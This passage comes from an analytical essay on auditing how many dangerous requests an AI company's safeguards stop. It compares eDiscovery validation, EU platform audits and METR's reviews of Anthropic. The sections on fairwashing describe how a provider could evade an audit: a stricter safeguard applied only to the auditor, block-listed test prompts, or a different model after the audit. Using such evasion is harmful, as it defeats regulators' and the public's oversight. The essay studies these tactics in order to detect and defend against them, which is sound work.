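The researchers also repeated the elusion tests in all ten of their categories with a different pair of reviewers. If people were mainly protecting their own work, the new pairs should have reported lower recall. They did so in three categories, but reported higher recall in six and the same in one. The new pairs worked for the same side of the lawsuit, so they may have shared the original reviewers' incentive. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about motives, but it shows clearly how much depends on the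 reader. In one category, recall fell from 89% to 15% when different people read the sample. (Grossman and Cormack, two of the researchers, developed one of the two search systems that the project compared, so they had an interest in the results as well.)

To check the company's choices, the auditor needs the sampled requests as well as the counts. The auditor can then relabel the requests under another criterion, and may find that a reported rate of 98% falls to 50%. Even so, the sample can't show what the log leaves out, or settle whether a harmless-looking fragment of a harmful project should count as harmful.

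The public can still learn something about danger from a figure based on the company's definition. The 490 stopped requests that meet the company's narrow definition are also dangerous under any wider one, so a reader who believes that there are at most 2,000 dangerous requests can conclude that recall is at least 24.5%. A bad result is even more informative, because a company has little reason to choose a definition that makes its safeguard look worse than it is.

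### Bias without bad faith

A company can adopt the narrow criterion without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose its staff list the kinds of request they consider dangerous, train a classifier on examples of each, and later write a test from the same list. The classifier scores 98% because it was trained on what the test covers. Any kind of request the staff didn't think of is missing from both the training data and the test, so the omission doesn't lower the score. For example, a test based on the taxonomy that OpenAI used throughout ChatGPT agent's safeguards would repeat any omissions in that taxonomy.

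Lawyers have the same problem when they use one set of decisions to train the search software, decide when to stop the search and validate it. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) argues that a recall estimate is valid only if the relevance labels are independent of the process being tested, and that lawsuits seldom meet this condition.

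An extreme case shows why reference labels should be independent of the system being tested. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, imagine that someone copies a set of reference labels and tests the copy against the original. Its recall and precision are both 100%. Against labels from another, equally competent team, both would be at most about 70%, because two teams typically agree on no more than about 70% of the documents that either calls relevant. If someone then changes 30% of the copy's "relevant" labels to "irrelevant", its recall is 70% against the original, which many lawyers would accept, but at most about 49% against the independent labels.

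If specialists disagree about dangerous requests even half as much as lawyers disagree about documents, an auditor should be suspicious of 99% recall on ordinary traffic. The criterion may be unusually clear, or the labels may come from the same people or definitions as the safeguard. A score of 99% is less surprising on a test set that leaves out disputed cases, as BioTIER does.

### The case for the company's own criteria

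The company has the logs, knows how people use its product and may employ more relevant specialists than any auditor. U.S. courts give some weight to this kind of advantage. ACEDS reports that in the lawsuit over insulin prices, the magistrate judge was reluctant to impose the other side's validation method because the party that holds the documents is best equipped to decide how to search them. The judge still rejected the company's plan because the company had not shown that its method was reasonable. It seems sensible for AI audits to work the same way, with the company free to propose a method but required to show that it is sound.

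Secrecy is another argument for keeping the work inside the company, because every outside group that holds hazardous test material could leak it.

Outsiders may also write poor criteria. They may classify a harmless topic as dangerous, and some developers might say this of the BioTIER theme that most models answer. If outsiders publish only the refusal rate on dangerous prompts, they reward over-refusal. A ranking by that rate would have given Anthropic no reason to reduce Claude Opus 5.5's refusals of harmless BioTIER prompts. Outsiders can also have an interest in the results, as when a firm that sells guard models gains from other companies' safeguards looking weak.

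No one can supply a perfectly neutral criterion either. In the Irish project, pairs of barristers with the same training and briefing agreed on between 56% and 97% of the documents they both read, depending on the category and the pair. For one category, the first pair agreed on 89% and a later pair on 56%. Lawyers who knew the case well checked some of the work and disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. The disagreements were often large. In one test with four grades of relevance, 113 of about 2,400 documents got the highest grade from one reader and the lowest from the other.

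An outsider's labels may be no more accurate than the company's, but the company did not use them to build the safeguard, so the outsider's mistakes are less likely to match the safeguard's.

### Blind labelling

In a lawsuit, the party that hands over documents also decides which ones are relevant, much as an AI company might label its own traffic. Lawyers have tried to solve this problem by hiding information from the people who label the documents.

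The procedure that Grossman and Cormack recommend has four steps:

1. Draw separate random samples from the documents that reviewers marked relevant, those they marked irrelevant, and those that the software excluded before anyone read them. The suggested sizes are 400, 400 and 1,600.
2. Shuffle the samples together and remove every sign of where each document came from.
3. Have an independent expert label each document.
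4. Sort the documents back into their groups, use the labels to estimate how many relevant ones each group holds, and calculate recall for the whole search.

They insist on hiding the origin because knowing it influences reviewers, whatever their motives. Even the order in which reviewers see the documents can affect their judgments.

They also describe a version with two equally qualified teams, which they believed nobody had yet used. Both teams label the shuffled sample. One team's labels become the reference, and the other team acts as a control. If the original search matches or beats the control team's recall and precision against that reference, it was about as good as having people read everything. This avoids the need for an absolute target, since even a recall of 75% would be a good result if the control team managed only 70%.

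The 2024 paper by Cormack and colleagues presents two strategies that place blind labels inside the search process so that lawyers can fairly compare its recall with that of an exhaustive manual review. The researchers illustrate both strategies with the litigation over the Irish insurer.

U.S. courts have ordered sampling from all three groups. Grossman, as a court-appointed special master, wrote an influential order for a 2018 antitrust case over chicken prices that required samples of 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed. *TAR 2.0… Show Me What Ya Got*, by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, describes the steps that follow. The company lists every sampled document in a table, with its label and the group it came from, and hands over any relevant ones it had left out. The two sides then discuss the recall estimate and the number and nature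 of the relevant documents found. An opponent can therefore object that the missed documents are few but important, which recall does not measure.

An auditor of an AI safeguard can shuffle stopped and passed requests in the same way, but must also hide the model's answers, because a refusal would reveal that the safeguard had stopped the request. If readers need to see an answer to judge how much it would help, the auditor could have a helpful-only version of the model answer every request. If ordinary readers or an AI grader read the passed requests first, the experts should receive the flagged ones mixed with stopped requests.

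Blind labelling removes the temptation to favour the safeguard, but it does not correct a bad criterion. Experts who apply the narrow criterion blind will still report 98%. The result also depends on the expert. Legal IT Insider's *Gen AI TAR* discusses a study in which one specialist read 1,000 documents blind and marked 73 as relevant. The researchers measured everything else against those labels, so the specialist had perfect recall by definition.

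Readers can also lose track of the criterion during a long project. At one stage of the Irish review, a barrister marked 97% of a batch as relevant, while two colleagues working on the same category had dropped to 15% and 3%. Harbison and colleagues detected this drift by giving each reader 10% of a partner's documents, but the check did not prevent it.

### Safeguards that treat the auditor differently

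A company that can recognise an auditor's requests could apply a stricter safeguard to them than to other users' requests. Researchers have studied this possibility in fairness audits, which check, for example, whether a lender's model approves loans at similar rates for two groups. The auditor often has only "black-box" access, so it can send queries and read the answers but can't see the model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) uses the term "fairwashing" for altering the model or its answers during an audit to make it appear fair.

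*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) states that an auditor with only one channel to the model cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The company can make its altered answers consistent with one another, so they look just like the answers of a fair model. The result covers every method of manipulation, because each has the same effect as changing some answers with a certain probability.

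A company can also pass an audit with one model and then use another. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company whose later model agrees with the audited one only on the inspected samples. It also cites an earlier proof that no black-box strategy is better than uniform random sampling if the class of possible models is flexible enough. Intuitively, when a model could behave in any way on items the auditor has not tried, the answers so far do not help the auditor decide which items to try next.

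A company may be able to pass an audit by changing only a few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) derives the smallest number that a company has to change to pass a fairness audit. For refusals, suppose a safeguard stops 360 of 400 dangerous test prompts (90%) and the company wants to show 99%. The safeguard then has to stop another 36. The company could add 36 of the missed prompts to a block list, which would have almost no effect on real users.

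The auditor's best defence is a second channel. Suppose the auditor sends some of the same prompts again through ordinary customer accounts that the company cannot recognise. Adapted to this case, the paper's formula for the chance of detection is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)^k

where n is the number of prompts in the test, m is the number of altered answers, k is the number of prompts that the auditor checks again, and q is the chance that checking an altered answer exposes it. With 36 alterations among 400 prompts and a q of 1, checking 32 prompts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one alteration. If q is one half, the auditor needs to check about 65.

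A single mismatch proves little in a refusal audit, because models answer partly at random. Sending all 400 prompts through both channels and comparing the refusal rates is safer. A fall from 99% to 90% would be much too large to explain by chance, though the company might still have an innocent explanation, such as different settings for different products. The company might also suspend the ordinary accounts before the auditor finished, so the auditor should get permission for unmarked accounts in advance, without telling the company which ones they are.

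Comparing the two channels does not expose a block list that applies to every customer, because both channels would refuse the same prompts. To detect such a list, the auditor needs prompts the company has never seen. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* similarly gives the auditor in a fairness audit their own labelled dataset for checking the platform's answers. If the company can't tell new test prompts from real requests, it can pass only by stopping dangerous requests in general, which is what the audit is supposed to encourage. Including harmless prompts in the same batch would reveal a safeguard that passes by refusing everything.

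Withheld prompts work only once, however, and they still need a criterion, whose writers may have the same blind spots as the company.

A random sample from past traffic is harder to manipulate in this way because the safeguard acted before the auditor chose the requests. The company would have to alter the log or leave something out of it. These results concern what a company could do, and they are not evidence that any AI developer treats auditors' requests differently.

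### Criteria from two sides, fixed before the test

An auditor can reduce the company's influence over the criterion by involving someone with the opposite interest. In lawsuits, both sides often negotiate the rules for a document search before it begins. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) is a template for such an agreement, written as a joint stipulation for a judge to approve. It specifies how the parties will validate the search, both numerically and qualitatively, and requires the party that holds the documents to reveal details of its process only where they are needed for trust. This limit on disclosure would suit AI companies, which have good reasons to keep some details of their safeguards secret.

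In an AI audit, the company and an outside group could each label the same requests under their own criterion. Suppose both count the 500 requests that meet the narrow criterion as dangerous, but only the outside group counts the other 1,500 that meet the wide criterion. The auditor would then report that the safeguard stopped 98% of the agreed requests and 50% of the outside group's full list. The report would also show that the two sides disagree about 1,500 requests, of which the safeguard stopped 510, and neither side would have to accept the other's criterion.

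If the two sides have to agree on a single criterion, they may bargain instead of describing the danger accurately. In the foreword to the protocol, the retired judge John Facciola complains that lawyers used to demand far more than they needed so that they could settle for less. Lawyers also have a judge to resolve disputes and an opponent who is harmed by a poor search. In an AI audit, the general public is at risk, and someone has to decide who represents it.

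Even without a second side, the auditor can report recall under several criteria. If the criteria are nested, readers need to read the sample only once, noting the narrowest criterion that each dangerous request meets. The table shows a likely result if the auditor reads the whole stopped pool and 300,000 passed requests.

| Criterion | Misses in the sample | Estimated recall | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
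| Narrow | 0 | 100% | 83% |
| Middle | 3 | 90% | 78% |
| Wide | 30 | 50% | 43% |

Dividing the error allowance so that all three bounds hold simultaneously would lower each a little. The wide criterion also takes more work, because readers have to look at whole conversations or accounts. The company can still headline the 100% figure, so the auditor should insist that it publish the figures together.

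The timing of these decisions also matters. In the middle row, the estimate of 100 misses in the whole pool rests on three requests. If the company persuades the auditor that one of them was harmless, estimated recall rises from 90% to 93%, and if it persuades the auditor about all three, estimated recall rises to 100%. Each argument might sound reasonable, since misses tend to be borderline cases. Publishing the criterion before the test makes such arguments harder, especially if disputed cases go to a panel that does not know which requests the safeguard stopped.

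A published criterion can still be too vague to limit anyone. One of the ten categories in the Irish project was ambiguous, and two elusion tests for that category estimated recall at 98% and 100%. Harbison and colleagues explain that the wording allowed reviewers to justify marking practically every document in the sample as irrelevant. A criterion needs worked examples near the boundary to prevent this, but publishing them could help people get past the safeguard. The company could publish the general rule and deposit the examples with the auditor before the test. The public would then have to trust the auditor to report any later change to the examples.

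## Who sets the criteria in current reviews and audit laws

The table shows how much of an audit the audited company controls in three existing arrangements, by listing who defines the danger, who chooses the sample, who labels it and who sees the result. The first two arrangements come from the EU's Digital Services Act and concern online platforms, but they are a useful precedent because platforms have already published figures under the Act.

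| Arrangement | Who defines the danger | Who chooses the sample | Who labels it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own reports under the Act | Lawmakers for illegal content, the platform for its own rules | The platform | The platform | Everyone |
| Annual audits under the Act | Lawmakers, with benchmarks from the platform | The auditor | The auditor, unless it relies on the platform's labels | The platform and regulators, then everyone, with possible cuts |
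| Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | Nobody sampled requests | Nobody labelled requests | Everyone, though Anthropic could have vetoed at least one review |

### Platforms' accuracy figures

The Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues point out that this wording does not specify what counts as a violation or which content the platform should test. A platform could define violations by the law or by its own terms of service, and it could test its filter on everything users can see or only on posts that users have reported.

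Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules and users report 400 of them. The filter catches 380 of the reported posts and 120 of the other 600. Its recall is 95% on the reported posts and 50% on all 1,000, and the Act's wording allows the platform to publish only the 95% figure.

Since July 2025, platforms have had less choice of metric. The reporting template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system. Platforms still choose how to test, because the regulation requires them to describe the "input criteria" and the method behind their figures but prescribes neither. The template also requires these figures "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this makes recall always 100%, because the posts a filter misses are not among those it removed.

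A more promising part of the template requires the platform to give a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as that content's share of all views. The platform may also report the "false omission rate", another name for elusion.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports that eight large platforms filed on the new template, for the second half of 2025. The table gives the platforms' own figures. The last column is a calculation from those figures:

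share of test items that break the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The term in brackets is the number of errors per violating item, with misses first and false alarms second. The formula assumes that each platform measured all three figures on the same items. If a platform averaged results from several classifiers, the implied share is only approximate.

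| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 3–10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | roughly 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
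| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

The four lowest recall figures come from tests in which at most about a tenth of the items seem to have broken the rules. Except for Snapchat's, the figures above 90% all come from tests in which more than half of the items did. A random sample of a large platform's content would contain few violations, so the high figures probably come from content already singled out, for example by user reports. Violations that nobody noticed would be missing from such a test, which would make recall look too high.

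Snapchat's figures cannot all describe one test. A precision of 94% and a recall of 95% on the same items would require an accuracy of about 90% or more, and Snapchat reports 84%. YouTube's recall figures for user content and ads are also hard to reconcile. Its user-content filter may find only one violation in about 670, or YouTube may have counted misses differently for the two. On the reported figures, the user-content filter would have had almost the same accuracy if it had removed nothing.

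Outsiders can't settle such questions from the Act's public database, where platforms must file a statement about each moderation decision. The database covers only content that platforms acted on, not content they missed, and it leaves out the content itself. Outsiders can still use it to check totals. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database held only about 170,000. An auditor who used the database as a sampling frame for removed content would have missed nearly all of it.

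The rate of successful appeals is no substitute for recall either, because people mostly appeal when a platform has removed their posts, so appeals reveal false alarms and very few misses. According to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook urged the company in 2019 to publish precision and recall. They also wanted it to publish the rate of successful appeals, but not as the only public measure of accuracy.

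### Benchmarks in the Act's annual audits

The largest platforms must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023) sets the rules for these audits. Before the audit starts, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor is supposed to base the audit criteria on them.

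If an auditor finds that a platform meets its benchmarks but doubts that the benchmarks are good enough, the rules call for a conclusion of "positive with comments". In the running example, a company might set itself a benchmark of 95% recall under the narrow criterion. The safeguard would pass, because its recall under that criterion is 98%. An auditor who preferred the wide criterion, under which recall is 50%, could say so in the comments, but the conclusion would still be positive.

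During the Commission's consultation, auditing firms said they would struggle to set criteria without benchmarks from the platforms or third parties. They also worried that their independence might suffer and that results would be hard to compare. Some respondents suggested that third parties could write the criteria, possibly through formal standards. That seems the better long-term solution, though relying on the platforms was understandable for the first audits, when no such standards existed.

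The auditor has much more freedom over the sample. The platform may not influence the methods, and it must give the auditor access to the staff, systems and data needed, including personal data. The auditor has to explain the size of each sample and how it was drawn. The aim is to minimise the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion than all the evidence would. By that standard, the customary legal sample of 383 would be hard to defend for a rare kind of violation.

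The rules also encourage auditors to run their own tests of algorithms, for example by reproducing a platform's accuracy figures. An auditor could therefore estimate a filter's recall, though the rules do not require it.

Two other provisions would be useful in AI audits. The platform must check that the auditor has not recently sold it related services, including tests of its moderation systems. The definition of a "misstatement" also covers errors, deliberate or not, in a testing environment that the platform provides. It would therefore cover a company giving its auditor a stricter version of its safeguard.

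The auditor gives its report to the platform, which must pass it to regulators within a month and publish it within three. The platform may cut confidential information from the public version, as well as details that would create serious security weaknesses.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions. A second METR review covers the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Neither review measured how many dangerous requests Anthropic's safeguards stop, but a company could commission the same form of review for its refusal figures.

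In both cases Anthropic defined the risk, wrote the argument and assembled most of the evidence. METR judged the argument by its own standards. It rated how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence for each claim and how rigorous the reasoning was, and stated whether it agreed.

For the sabotage review, METR had far better access than an ordinary reader. It received the full text of the report, including five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique. It also asked the company more than two dozen questions. It learned from the answers, for example, that an automated scan had failed on 4% of Anthropic's training environments, and that staff had then done a basic check of those by hand. An auditor of refusals would want the same information about any traffic that a classifier failed to process.

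METR also questioned a survey in which none of 16 Anthropic employees believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. A recall audit would have a similar problem if the company challenged every miss and nobody rechecked the requests labelled harmless, because only the mistakes that hurt the company would be corrected.

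In its review of the research section, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative when summarising a survey about use of the model. The error was small, but the survey had few respondents, and METR criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions. An auditor of refusals could make the same mistake by counting requests that reviewers couldn't label as if they were harmless. It is safer to report those requests separately and calculate recall twice, counting them first as harmful and then as harmless.

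METR found the evidence in the research section inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. In the sabotage review, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. The findings were fairly critical even though the reviews relied heavily on the company's cooperation.

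Anthropic also had some control over publication. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the sabotage review before it appeared. As a result, METR reworded one minor point about how the model was trained. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, a power METR hopes to remove from future arrangements. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if it had never appeared.

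A reviewer who works from a company's documents can find weak arguments and counting errors, but is much less likely to find something the company has overlooked. METR did not review the part of the February risk report on biological weapons. Even if it had, it could hardly have found the gap in the contractors' traffic from Anthropic's documents, because Anthropic itself had not noticed the gap.

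### Newer laws and voluntary promises

Some AI laws also leave much of the standard to the developer. Anthropic says that its Frontier Compliance Framework describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and that it uses the framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. A developer can follow such a framework and still have a safeguard with low recall if the framework sets no target for recall or measures it under a narrow criterion.

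Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor can establish whether a developer kept its promises, but this is informative about coverage only if the developer promised a particular recall, under a stated criterion and on a stated kind of traffic.

A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Each body would have proposed its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, so the standard would have come from outside the developer. The 2025 text of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required auditors to enrol with the state. Neither version required a recall estimate.

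Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when it lacks the information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a serious risk. It measures the developer against the Act as well as the developer's own framework. The Act does not require a recall estimate, but the AI Office could produce one for a set of test requests by choosing the criterion, the requests and the graders. To estimate recall on real traffic, it would also need the developer's logs.

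Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A promise to appoint an auditor does not settle what the auditor will measure or whose definition of danger the auditor will use.

In the same month, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. This could be a large improvement, because the evaluators could sample traffic before the company deletes it and see each change to the safeguard as it happens. But they would need access to the logs, their own criterion and the right to publish a bad result.

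### Safeguard tests by government institutes

Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are among the organisations that have tested its models. A government institute can write its own test requests and grade the answers without relying on the company for fees, but it usually needs the company to grant access to a model before release.

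The UK institute knew the policy that OpenAI's monitors enforce when it tested GPT-5. If a tester counts only breaches of such a policy as failures, the company still decides what counts as dangerous. Published results should therefore state which criterion the testers used.

Anthropic says that eligible external evaluations use settings that prevent it from storing the content. This makes it easier to keep test prompts secret, but evaluators have to keep complete records themselves, including the version of the safeguard they tested, because they can't get the answers from the company later.

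Government institutes may be the best place to keep sealed sets of hazardous prompts, because they can employ cleared specialists, store the material securely, and have no product to sell. An institute could send part of a sealed set, mixed with harmless prompts, to each company's complete system. Without revealing the prompts, it could then publish the share of each kind that the system stopped.
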